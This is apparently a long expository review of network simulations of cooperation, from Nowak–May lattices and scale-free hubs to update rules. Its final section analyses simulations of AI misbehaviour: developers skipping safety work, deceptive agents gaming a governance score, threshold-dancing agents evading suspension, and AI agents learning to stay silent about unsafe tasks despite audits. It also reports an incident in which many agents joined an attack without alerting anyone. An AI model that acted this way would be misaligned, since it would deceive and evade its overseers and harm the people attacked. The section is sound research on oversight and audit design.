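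On a star where one of the four leaves is the only defector, the centre receives 3 from each of the other three leaves and loses 1 on each of its four links, so it earns 9 − 4 = 5. The defecting leaf earns 3 and each cooperating leaf earns 2. The defector's only neighbour is the centre, which earns more, so the defector copies it and everyone cooperates after one round.

The centre earns more than the defector because it has four links and the defector has one. A modeller can easily take that advantage away:

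| Star with | Centre earns | Defecting leaf earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| total payoffs | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 | all cooperate after one round |
| payoffs divided by degree | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | all defect after two rounds |
| a fee of 0.7 per link | 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 | 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 | all defect after two rounds |

In the last two cases the centre copies the defecting leaf. It then earns 3 from each of the remaining cooperators, and they copy it. The fee has this effect once it exceeds two thirds, because the leaf's payoff of 3 − fee is then higher than the centre's 5 − 4 × fee. The fee would change nothing on the ring, because everyone there has two links and pays the same.

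The outcome also depends on where the defector starts. If it starts at the centre, it earns 4 × 3 = 12 and each leaf loses 1, so all the leaves defect after one round.

These runs show that these payoffs and this update rule are enough for a well-connected cooperator to get a defector to switch to cooperating, but not that this happens in any real network. Showing that would require measuring whether well-connected members earn more, what their links cost them, and whom members copy. Large simulations can rule out a lucky start or a quirk of a small network as the explanation for a result, but they have the same limit.

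### Clusters of cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, and much of the research on network reciprocity began with their result. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* rebuilds their model. Each agent plays its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it plays, while a defector earns 1.85. Nobody earns anything from a defector. All agents then simultaneously copy the best earner in their neighbourhood.

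In a well-mixed population, defectors would take over. On a grid that starts with 90% cooperators, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up. The share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from most starting points.

The payoffs at the edge of a block explain why neither side wins. Along a straight edge, a cooperator meets five other cooperators and itself, so it earns 6. The defector facing it meets three cooperators and earns 1.85 for exploiting each one, or 5.55 in total, so the cooperators advance. But a defector at the corner of a square block of defectors meets five cooperators and earns 9.25. Even a cooperator with no defectors around it earns only 9, so the defectors advance at corners. Both conditions hold only if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2.

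The result also depends on the unusual rule that agents also play themselves. Without self-play, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster of cooperators earns 5, and the edge advances only if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is below 5/3. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of online simulations, gives roughly the same limit for the survival of cooperators under a deterministic update rule. Above that limit, all agents soon defect. Noise in the update rule or the grid tends to lower the limit further.

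Such a grid, or lattice, differs from a well-mixed population because each agent has few neighbours and those neighbours are often neighbours of one another, a property called clustering. To separate the two effects, *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) compared lattices with random networks in which every agent had the same number of neighbours. A square lattice with four neighbours per agent has no clustering, and it gave much the same results as the random network. With six or eight neighbours, about 40% of the pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, and the lattice gave very different results from the random network.

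Clustering helps a group of cooperators grow because an agent that joins by copying one member is probably also linked to some of that member's neighbours, most of whom cooperate. Roca and colleagues made small-world networks by redirecting about one link in a hundred to create shortcuts. The shortcuts hardly changed the final level of cooperation, but the population reached it sooner.

Clustering can also support cooperation through reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks* (Neumann, 2020) simulated agents who decide whether to help a neighbour based on what they have heard about it. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. The recipient always updates its opinion of the helper. Each of the recipient's neighbours has a 50% chance of hearing the news, and each of their neighbours then has a 25% chance.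 Helping survived in populations of up to 20,000, and strongly clustered networks sustained more of it than random ones. This is presumably because news that travels only two or three steps is more useful when the agents who hear it are the ones who will meet the helper next.

### What hubs earn

On a lattice, every agent has the same number of neighbors. In 2005, Santos and Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, where a few agents have far more neighbors than the rest. They reported that cooperators dominated at every value of the temptation payoff they tried, from 1 to 2.

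The mechanism is the same as on the star. A cooperating hub collects payoffs from many neighbours, so they copy it, and their cooperation raises its income further. A defecting hub does well at first, but its neighbours copy it too, and soon it has nobody left to exploit. The hub can then copy a less connected cooperator that earns more. A large network usually still has cooperators when the hub's income falls, but the five-agent star with a defecting centre has none left by then, so its centre never switches.

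Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005), tested how much cooperation in scale-free networks depends on adding up a hub's payoffs. They used networks of 10,000 agents with an average of four links each and ran the game for 11,000 steps. Each agent compared itself with one randomly chosen neighbour and copied it only if the neighbour had earned more, with a probability proportional to the gap. When they compared total payoffs, as Santos and Pacheco had done, cooperators again dominated throughout. When they divided each agent's payoff by its number of links and changed nothing else, cooperators almost vanished above a temptation of 1.4.

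Wu and colleagues also tried two other update rules with average payoffs. When agents copied the best earner, cooperators survived at every level of temptation, but their share fell quickly as temptation rose. Under the Fermi rule, which sometimes lets an agent copy a neighbour that earned less, cooperators died out above a certain level of temptation, and more noise lowered that threshold. They repeated all three tests on a random network in which every agent had exactly four neighbours. The results were broadly similar, so with average payoffs the hubs gave cooperation no clear advantage.

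The right way to score agents depends on how they benefit from their interactions. Adding up payoffs suits agents that earn more with each extra partner, while averaging them suits agents that others judge by how well a typical encounter goes. To apply the scale-free result to real software agents, a modeller would need to know whether agents with many partners gain influence from the volume of their dealings.

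A hub's advantage grows further if each cooperator divides one contribution among its neighbours, as in the public goods game. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports the same effect in a two-player version on networks of 1,000 agents. If the centre of the star divides its contribution, each leaf gets a quarter of the benefit. The centre then earns 9 − 1 = 8, and the defecting leaf earns only 0.75.

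Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found that cooperation in large simulated networks needed some inequality in the number of connections between hubs and other agents, but that a moderate amount gave the best results. Their paper, *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, varied this inequality between the two extremes that earlier work had concentrated on. Experimenters have since studied whether hubs help people to cooperate.

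### What a link costs

In most of these models, having a link does not itself reduce an agent's payoff. Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007) subtracted an amount, h, from an agent's payoff for each link, whatever the agent's strategy. Before this subtraction, two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 agents, with eight links each on average, with random networks in which every agent had exactly eight. Agents updated their strategies by the same rule that Santos and Pacheco had used, and each run lasted 5,000 generations.

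When everyone had eight links, the fee had no effect, because it lowered all payoffs by the same amount. On the scale-free networks its effect was large:

| Fee per link (h) | Who earned most | Result on scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.24 | hubs | cooperation spread outwards from the hubs |
| 0.24 to 2 | agents with few links | the advantage over the regular network shrank and then disappeared |
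| 2 or more | agents with few links | about half the agents still cooperated at the end, as at the start |

The switch happens at a low fee, about a quarter of what a cooperator earns from another cooperator. At a fee of 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators than regular ones for values of T up to 1.4. At a fee of 0.6, this held only for T up to 1.1, and at a fee of 1 scale-free networks had no advantage. When fees were low, hubs seldom changed strategy and their neighbours followed them, but at fees above 0.24, hubs changed strategy more often than agents with few links.

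The last row of the table, with a high fee and a high temptation, comes from an unfinished run, so it is weak evidence that scale-free networks promote cooperation. Half the agents were cooperating, more than would in a regular network. But agents with few links lost least, so they kept their original strategies, some for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects the share of cooperators to fall if the simulation runs long enough.

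An entry fee may help cooperators when agents can choose whether to pay it. In *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions* (2021), agents choose between two public goods games, one with an entry fee and one without. Defectors mostly join the free game, so cooperators who pay to enter the other can earn more among themselves, even though the fee buys them nothing directly.

A fee can also protect cooperators by excluding agents who can no longer pay it. In *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2016), an agent is disqualified if its wealth falls too low. With a moderate fee, defectors do well at first but soon exhaust the cooperators around them and become disqualified. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster are also disqualified, and they form a barrier between the defectors and the qualified cooperators inside.

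### A game in which clusters can do harm

In the snowdrift game, a player who cooperates alone can still gain, whereas in the donation game they always lose. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 3 to each driver, and the effort of clearing the road subtracts 1. If both shovel, they split the effort and get 2.5 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a well-mixed population settles into a mix of cooperators and defectors, with 80% cooperating at these payoffs.

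In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduces cooperation in this game, even though the game is more favourable to cooperators. They used a lattice with eight neighbours per agent and varied the temptation to defect. Compared with a well-mixed population, the lattice raised cooperation a little when the temptation was low, but reduced it when the temptation was medium or high. Cooperators start to form groups, but this raises the payoffs of nearby defectors more than those of the cooperators. Some cooperators therefore defect, and the group breaks up before it can grow.

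Other researchers have run almost the same game with different results. Killingback and Doebeli found in 1996 that a lattice increased cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli had seen a lattice lower cooperation under some conditions and raise it under others, but in 2005 Sysi-Aho and colleagues found the opposite effect in both cases.

Roca and colleagues point out that these studies used different update rules. Killingback and Doebeli's agents copied the best earner nearby. Hauert and Doebeli's agents compared themselves with one random neighbour, as in the scale-free simulations. Sysi-Aho and colleagues' agents chose the better reply to what their neighbours were doing, without copying anyone. The review *Evolutionary game theory* also attributes the apparent contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game to the update rules, and finds no such difference in how clusters grow in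 the two games.

### When agents update, and by what rule

The agents in Nowak and May's model all change strategy at the same instant (synchronous updating), which few real populations do. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), reran the model with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. With synchronous updating, the defector gave rise to an intricate symmetrical pattern, and both strategies were still present after 217 generations. When agents instead changed one at a time (asynchronous updating), everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened whenever the starting population included at least one defector.

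The payoffs at a straight edge between cooperators and defectors may explain why. When all the defectors along the edge switch together, the cooperators gain a whole row. If only one switches, it sticks out from the edge and meets three other cooperators and itself, so it earns 4. The defectors on either side of it now meet four cooperators each and earn 4 × 1.85 = 7.4. The lone switcher's best-paid cooperating neighbor earns only 7, so the switcher goes back to defecting. A defector that sticks out into a block of cooperators has more cooperators to exploit, so defection keeps spreading.

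Asynchronous updating can also preserve cooperation. If the agents on the ring of five update one at a time, the first to change must be C or E, because nobody else sees a better-paid agent with a different strategy. If C switches to defection first, C and D earn 3 each, B and E earn 1 each, and A still earns 4. B and E keep cooperating because they both see A, a cooperator who earns more than either defector. C and D keep defecting because they see nobody who earns more than they do. The ring therefore stays at three cooperators, whereas synchronous updating left none. EvoLudo also includes a snowdrift simulation in which asynchronous updating produces more cooperation than synchronous updating.

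In an intermediate case, Huberman and Glance had agents update one at a time but rely on out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more agents ended up cooperating. Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperation survived in many different settings. Roca and colleagues later tested both kinds of updating across many more games and found little difference in most of them. The main exception was a small set of games in which agents copied the best earner and the temptation to defect was high. Huberman and Glance had picked one of these, so their result is correct but applies to few games.

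The choice of whom to copy has a much wider effect. Roca and colleagues tested 1,681 games for each combination of network and update rule, with 10,000 agents and 100 runs per game. The games included the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates but a costly one if it doesn't. On lattices with clustering, they found these differences from a well-mixed population:

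| Game | Agents copy the best earner | Agents copy a better-paid random neighbour with some probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | more cooperation | almost no effect |
| Snowdrift | more cooperation | less cooperation |
| Stag hunt | much more cooperation | much more cooperation |

Nowak and May's result therefore depends on agents always copying the best earner. Under that rule, the edge of a cluster moves forward as a line. When copying is partly random, the edge becomes irregular, and cooperators lose most of the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt was the only game in which a lattice helped cooperators under every rule, though the effect was much weaker under one of them.

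This contradicts an earlier survey of the same games, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, which found that the benefits of a lattice barely depend on the update rule. Roca and colleagues object that Hauert's simulations ran for only 48 steps on a grid of 51 × 51 agents, when the population needs well over 1,000 steps to settle. Hauert stopped early to keep the limited size of the grid from affecting the result, but Roca and colleagues answer that the way to check for such effects is to use a larger grid. Their argument is stronger, because clusters near the boundary between full cooperation and full defection grow slowly, and a short run can't show whether cooperation or defection will prevail.

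Roca and colleagues also varied the strength of selection with the Fermi rule. Under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly influenced whom agents copied, the lattice made much less difference. This matters when comparing simulations with the theorems about death-birth and birth-death updating, which assume weak selection. Because so much depended on such details, Roca and colleagues thought it implausible that general laws would cover a wide range of practical cases.

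Smaller modelling choices can matter too. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) notes that giving every agent a starting payoff of zero, instead of letting it play one round first, can change the results considerably. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023) varies how many neighbours an agent can observe before it decides. On small-world and scale-free networks, observing more neighbours lowered the benefit needed for cooperation, but only if agents also took their own payoff into account. If they ignored it, the number of neighbours observed made no difference as long as it was more than one.

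### Agents that choose among four strategies

When agents copy their neighbours, a strategy that no neighbour uses can return only by mutation. *Behavior of Self-Motivated Agents in Complex Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2016) removes this limit. Its "self-motivated" agents know what all their neighbours are doing, calculate what each of four strategies would earn, and pick the best, even if no neighbour uses it.

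A cooperator gives 100 to each neighbour that takes part in the game, and loses 5 per neighbour. A defector receives these gifts but incurs a penalty for every punisher next to it. A punisher also receives them, and loses a smaller amount for every defector it punishes. A loner stays out and gets 12.5 per link whatever its neighbours do. Kim and Lee give the penalty and the punisher's loss as 150 and 50 in their text but as 50 and 15 in a list of parameters, so it isn't clear which values produced their results.

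With these payoffs and the larger penalties, an agent with eight neighbours cooperates only if at least one of them is a punisher, at least one is a defector and at least two cooperate. If there is no punisher, the agent can defect without being punished. If there is no defector, it can become a punisher without reducing its payoff, since it has nobody to punish. It needs two cooperating neighbours because a single one brings in 100, which is no more than a loner earns from eight links.

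Kim and Lee ran each setting 30 times and reported the results for 1,000 agents. When every agent chose anew at each step and none mutated, a grid with eight neighbours per agent ended with 269 cooperators, 201 defectors, 335 loners and 194 punishers. With four neighbours, loners rose to 737 and cooperators fell to 72. An agent with fewer neighbours is less likely to have a cooperator among them, and an agent with no cooperating neighbours can earn a reward only by staying out, as loners do.

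Mutation had opposite effects on different networks. The table gives the average number of cooperators out of 1,000 agents when every agent chose at each step:

| Network | No mutation | Mutation rate of 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 neighbours | 72 | 0.3 |
| Grid, 8 neighbours | 269 | 1 |
| Lattice, 16 neighbours | 192 | 127 |
| Small-world | 220 | 242 |
| Random | 30 | 0.2 |
| Scale-free | 0 | 114 |

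Random changes of strategy, or mutations, had opposite effects on the two networks, so results from one would have been a poor guide to the other. On the grid with eight neighbours, a few mutations destroyed a stable arrangement. When a cooperator mutated, its neighbours lost income and reconsidered their strategies, and the disturbance spread until nearly every agent was a loner. On the scale-free network, every connected agent became a loner without mutation, and mutation brought the other strategies back.

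The damage on the grid also depended on how many agents reconsidered at once. When only one agent in a thousand chose at each step, with the mutation rate unchanged, the eight-neighbour grid kept 378 cooperators, because neighbours had less chance to react to a random change before it was reversed. However, some of Kim and Lee's results at low participation rates are uninformative. When mutation was a hundred times as frequent as choice, each strategy ended up with about 250 agents. This puts Kim and Lee's measure of coexistence close to its maximum, but assigning strategies at random would give the same numbers.

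The starting arrangement mattered most on networks where some agents have more neighbours than others. On a random network, Kim and Lee changed only the initial placement of the four types and got different stable populations. If an agent with 100 neighbours starts as a cooperator, all 100 benefit, and many more cooperators survive to the end. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that, under weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it starts with more neighbours.

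## Simulations built to study misbehaviour by AI systems

Most of the simulations described so far use "cooperate" and "defect" as general labels. Since about 2020, researchers have built similar simulations in which the moves represent behaviour specific to AI, such as skipping safety work or staying silent about a dangerous task. In one early example, the agents are teams that develop AI. In more recent ones, they are AI systems, which follow fixed rules or learn from rewards.

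### Developers in a race

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models an AI race on a network. Each agent is a team of developers that runs a separate two-player race against each neighbour. A team either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost 1 per round and slow the team down, so an unsafe team works s times as fast. A race takes W rounds at the safe speed. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, and teams that finish together split it. During the race, the two teams also share 4 units of product income per round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team gets none of it if customers find out about its shortcuts. An unsafe team may also cause a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

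With s = 1.5, the formulas give these average earnings per round:

| | Short race, safe rival | Short race, unsafe rival | Long race, safe rival | Long race, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 51 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe team | 75.6 | 38.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The short race lasts 100 rounds, with a 50% risk of disaster and a 50% chance that customers find out. The long race lasts a million rounds, with a 10% risk and a 60% chance.

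In the short race, the prize outweighs everything else, creating a prisoner's dilemma in which skipping precautions means defecting. Leaving out the small product income, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. In a well-mixed population, however, safety becomes the more successful strategy only above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Cimpeanu and colleagues see a case for regulation between these values. In the long race, the prize is too distant to matter. A team earns more by taking precautions whatever its rival does, although two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones.

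These thresholds are based only on the teams' own earnings. In the model, a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that caused it but harms nobody else, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable in a short race. Including any loss to the public would lower the level of risk at which safety is better for everyone.

On a square lattice, teams behaved almost as they did in a well-mixed population. On scale-free networks of 1,000 teams with four links each on average, far fewer teams were unsafe in the short race, especially when the network was highly clustered. In the long race, more teams were unsafe on the same networks. This increase occurred mostly where unsafe behaviour benefited the teams as a group, but sometimes where it did not.

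The advantage of scale-free networks depends on adding up a team's earnings from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of links, the results were again close to those of the lattice. Wu and colleagues had found the same for the prisoner's dilemma. Adding up earnings may suit income from products, but it is hard to defend for the main prize, which represents supremacy in AI, because a team with 50 neighbours can win that prize 50 times.

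Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced some teams to stay safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In the short race, unsafe development fell sharply once the hubs were committed, and committing teams with fewer links had less additional effect. In the long race, committing the largest hub alone was usually enough to make all 1,000 teams safe, even when the group would have earned more by taking risks. In a well-mixed population, committing 10% of the teams changed little. Influencing a few developers would therefore be enough for a regulator only if the industry has real hubs and other developers copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite evidence that links among firms are very uneven, but they did not run the model on a measured network.

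Han and colleagues have also modelled the race with rewards and penalties (2021) and with voluntary safety commitments (2022). Neither model includes a network, so they don't show how a network would change the effect of these measures.

### Taxes, audits and seven types of agent

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested specific rules for governing AI agents. Their simulation, SWARM, has no network. One agent proposes an interaction, and another accepts or rejects it. The agents come in seven types:

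- honest agents make steady progress on their tasks;
- opportunistic agents make less effort and ignore harm to others;
- deceptive agents make their work look good but achieve nothing;
- adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible;
- adaptive adversarial agents behave well for a while after a suspension, then start again;
- cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record;
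- threshold dancers behave just well enough to avoid suspension.

The simulation gives every interaction a score p, the estimated probability that it is beneficial. The agent that proposed it then receives

Payoff = θ × S − τ − c − ρ × E + w × r

where S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻ is the expected value of the interaction and E = (1 − p) × h is the expected harm to others. A good outcome is worth s⁺, a bad one loses s⁻, and h is the size of the harm. The proposer gets a share θ of the value and pays its partner τ. The partner's payoff has the same form, with the remaining share of S and with τ added.

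Each rule changes one part of this equation. Taxes and audit penalties increase the cost c. Reputation, r, adds a bonus with weight w, and a rule can make it fade over time. The weight ρ sets how much an agent's harm to others counts against it. A further rule, the circuit breaker, suspends agents whose recent interactions score too badly.

For example, suppose p = 0.7, s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1, h = 2 and the two agents split the value equally. Then S is 1.1 and E is 0.6. Without taxes, transfers or reputation, each agent earns 0.55 if ρ = 0 and 0.25 if ρ = 0.5, but loses 0.05 if ρ = 1.

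Aiersilan and Savitt changed one rule at a time. They measured welfare and "toxicity", which is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions:

| Rule | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0 to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136.2 to 72.4 |
| Chance of an audit | 0 to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 111.9 to 106.7 |
| Reputation kept from one period to the next | 70% to 100% | 0.303 to 0.292 | 108.2 to 117.7 |
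| Toxicity that triggers suspension | 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147.0 to 108.5 |
| Weight on harm to others (ρ) | 0 to 1 | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262.1 to −67.5 |

The last row uses a different configuration, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

Taxes and audits could hardly have made these agents behave better, because most of them follow fixed rules and do not respond to costs. Aiersilan and Savitt list this as a limitation of their study. The fixed rules also explain why welfare appears to collapse in the last row. It falls by about 33 each time ρ rises by 0.1, as it would if the agents did the same things and were charged more for them. The figures are consistent with welfare being a simple sum of the agents' payoffs. That sum leaves out harm to others when ρ = 0 and counts it twice when ρ = 1, because both agents are then charged for all of it. At ρ = 0.5, where the harm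 is counted once, welfare is 97. In a separate simulation where agents could adjust which interactions they accepted, toxicity at ρ = 1 was 34% lower than with a fixed standard, and welfare was much higher.

Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without reducing toxicity. But the strict scenario had seven agents, one of them adversarial, while the ungoverned scenario had five, none of them adversarial. The payoffs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. In the strict scenario, the suspension rule did reduce toxicity when its threshold was 0.35. At thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, toxicity was about 0.33, so the best setting may be specific to this group of agents.

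Another problem is that toxicity depends on the same score that deceptive agents manipulate. Task progress makes up 40% of the score, and signs of rework, rejections by checkers and the partner's engagement make up 20% each. A deceptive agent that makes no progress but looks perfect on the other three would get p = 0.77, slightly above the honest agents' average of 0.74, so successful deception would barely register as toxic.

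The simulation can also score the behaviour of language models. In 54 runs with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hostile instructions had no statistically significant effect in any of 19 comparisons. Aiersilan and Savitt treat this as a sign of robustness, but they note that their small samples could have missed a real effect. GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 trades in a market with deceptive partners. All three are old models, and these tests did not measure whether taxes or audits would change a language model's behaviour.

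### When honest agents increase deception

In Song and colleagues' deception game, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators, and investigators beat deceivers. With the main settings, the population cycles through the three strategies whether the network is a lattice, scale-free or complete.

Song and colleagues then fixed a randomly chosen share of the agents as either truth-tellers or investigators and measured what the others did. Committed truth-tellers increased deception over a wide range of shares, while committed investigators reduced it and increased truth-telling. The table gives the strongest effect on each network:

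| Network | Most deceivers among the other agents | Most truth-tellers among the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 85%, with 13% committed truth-tellers | 66%, with 29% committed investigators |
| Scale-free | 89%, with 2% committed truth-tellers | 74%, with 1% committed investigators |
| Complete | 70%, with 30% committed truth-tellers | 80%, with 20% committed investigators |

Song and colleagues attribute the rise in deception to the steady supply of honest agents that deceivers can exploit. The payoffs suggest that committed truth-tellers also help deceivers by driving out investigators, the only strategy that beats deception. An investigator loses 0.25 to each truth-teller it meets but gains only 0.15 from each deceiver.

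Adding more committed agents eventually weakens the effect. On the lattice, the effect peaks when one of the three strategies almost disappears for long periods and the population no longer completes the full cycle. Beyond that point, the remaining agents settle into a nearly constant mix.

The benefit of investigators depends on the game's payoffs, which measure how far an agent gets ahead of its partner. A truth-teller therefore gains 0.25 when an investigator loses 0.25 by checking. If payoffs measured money or time instead, the truth-teller would gain nothing, and the cycle might look quite different. The investigators also never make mistakes, unlike real fact-checkers and monitoring systems.

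Some of the differences between networks in the table may come from stronger selection and not from the pattern of links. Agents add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, and the noise level is the same on every network. A given difference in earnings per neighbour therefore counts about 225 times as much on the complete network, where each agent has 899 neighbours, as on the lattice, where each has four.

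Song and colleagues also tested a penalty for exposed deceivers and found that it didn't stabilise truth-telling. But in their formula, a deceiver who meets an investigator receives

(γ − θ) × (1 − ε)

where γ is the cost of checking, θ the cost of deceiving and ε the size of the penalty. With γ = 0.25 and θ = 0.4, the deceiver loses 0.15 if there is no penalty and only 0.03 if ε = 0.8. The "penalty" makes exposure cheaper, so this test says little about whether real penalties would work.

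### Learners that care about some of their neighbours

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* replaces fixed strategies with neural networks that learn from rewards. The agents, five in most runs, play one of two games. In Harvest, they pick apples that grow back only if enough remain. In Cleanup, apples grow only while an agent removes waste from the water supply, and removing waste earns no reward.

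All the agents share one world and can affect one another directly. The network decides only whose rewards an agent counts in addition to its own:

Total reward = own reward + α × (rewards of all neighbours) + β × (rewards of neighbours in the same triangle) + ω × (rewards of neighbours on the way to the most central agent)

A triangle is three agents that are all linked to one another. In the main experiments, one of the three weights is 1 and the other two are 0.

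In Cleanup, changing the weights could reverse an agent's role. On the star network, when agents cared about all their neighbours, the hub only cleaned in all five repetitions. When agents cared only about neighbours on the way to the most central agent, each leaf cared about the hub, but the hub cared about nobody because it was already the most central. The hub then almost only harvested, while the leaves took on the cleaning.

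When agents cared only about neighbours in the same triangle, the members of each triangle divided the work, with some cleaning nearly all the time and others mostly harvesting. Agents outside the triangles never cleaned and relied on the work of those inside.

The hub is willing to clean because of how the formula adds up rewards. The hub of a five-agent star adds four other agents' rewards in full to its own, so its own reward carries a fifth of the weight. A leaf adds only the hub's reward to its own, so its own carries half. In effect, the formula makes agents more altruistic the more neighbours they have. If agents counted their neighbours' average reward instead, the hub would have less reason to do all the cleaning.

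In Harvest, an agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. When agents cared about all their neighbours, the best-connected ones were usually among those that fired most, and they collected the fewest apples. The study interprets this as policing, because these agents seemed to be protecting the apples for the neighbours they cared about. On the star network, the hub learned to police in only two of five runs. In the other three, the leaves fired at one another to get more for themselves. An agent that fires often may therefore be protecting the group or exploiting it.

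### Learning to stay silent

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies a team of AI agents that can report unsafe tasks. The network links agents to the tasks they witness. Each task has several witnesses, and a report by any one of them stops it. The whole team shares the reward for completed tasks, safe or unsafe, so a report reduces the reward for every agent, including the reporter. To counter this, an auditor checks agents at random and fines any that did not report an unsafe task they witnessed.

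Suppose that all the agents share one policy, meaning the learned rule that chooses their actions, as copies of a single AI model might. Each stays silent with probability p, independently of the others. If every unsafe task has k witnesses, then

Expected team reward = B × pᵏ − D × p

where B is the total benefit of the tasks and D is the total expected cost of silence, including fines. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4:

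| Probability of silence (p) | Income from tasks | Cost of silence | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best if everyone always reports. But if all the agents are silent and each begins to report 10% of the time, the team loses about a third of its income while its costs fall by only a tenth. Training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the reward, so a team that starts above p = 0.72 goes back to silence. It can escape silence only if D exceeds k × B (4 in this example), although always reporting is the best policy once D exceeds 1.

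Casheekar and Tangirala found two ways to avoid this extra cost. One is to give the witnesses of each task different policies. The auditor can then concentrate on one group until its members learn to report regardless of what the others do. Their reports stop the tasks they witness, so the other groups no longer gain by staying silent about those tasks. The other way is to have all the agents act on the same random draw, so that either everyone reports or nobody does. The expected reward then becomes (B − D) × p, and training favours reporting whenever D exceeds B.

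They tested this with small neural networks on 24 witness networks, each with 64 agents and 128 tasks. The agents had already learned to stay silent and reported only about once in 100,000 decisions. They also had to learn to let legitimate tasks go ahead. A run succeeded if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones were completed. With the same audit budget, the results were:

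| How agents shared policies | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, separate draws | 99.99% | 0 |
| Groups of the same sizes, members shuffled | 84.8% | 0 |
| Witnesses of the same task in different groups | 51.2% | 9 |
| One policy, one draw for everyone | below 0.01% | 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 34 percentage points compared with shuffled groups. But the auditor had planned its checks for the separated groups. When the shuffled groups got checks designed for them, the difference fell to 26 points, and also doubling both budgets reduced it to 5. Separation therefore helps most when audits are scarce. Even then, most runs failed, and eight of the nine successes came from ring-shaped networks.

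The single draw worked every time, but it also changed how the agents learned, because they only tried reporting together or staying silent together. Casheekar and Tangirala did not separate this effect from the change in expected reward. Real agents that see different messages and act at different times might be hard to coordinate this way.

The trap also depends on when agents are fined. An audited agent is fined for staying silent even if another witness has stopped the task. In an example with two witnesses, fining silent agents only when the unsafe task was completed removed the trap without changing the total fine. This might be easier for an auditor than reorganising the agents, but the auditor would still have to recognise which tasks were unsafe, which the model assumes it can always do.

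Casheekar and Tangirala relate their work to an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the transcripts they reviewed, investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human. But those agents had separate tasks and no team reward, so the mechanism in this game does not explain their silence.

### What the studies varied and what they assumed

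| Study | What it varied | What it assumed | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | network, disaster risk, speed, chance of discovery, committed teams | size of the prize, cost of safety, no harm to outsiders | none; its agents are developers |
| Aiersilan and Savitt | taxes, audits, reputation, suspensions, weight on harm | behaviour of each type, formula for p | a few small tests with old models |
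| Song and colleagues | network, committed agents, cost of deceiving, exposure penalty | gain from deceiving, cost of checking, perfect investigators | none |
| *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* | network, whose rewards count | adding up neighbours' rewards, rules of the two games | none |
| Casheekar and Tangirala | shared policies, random draws, placement and number of audits | team reward, size of fines, perfect audits | none |

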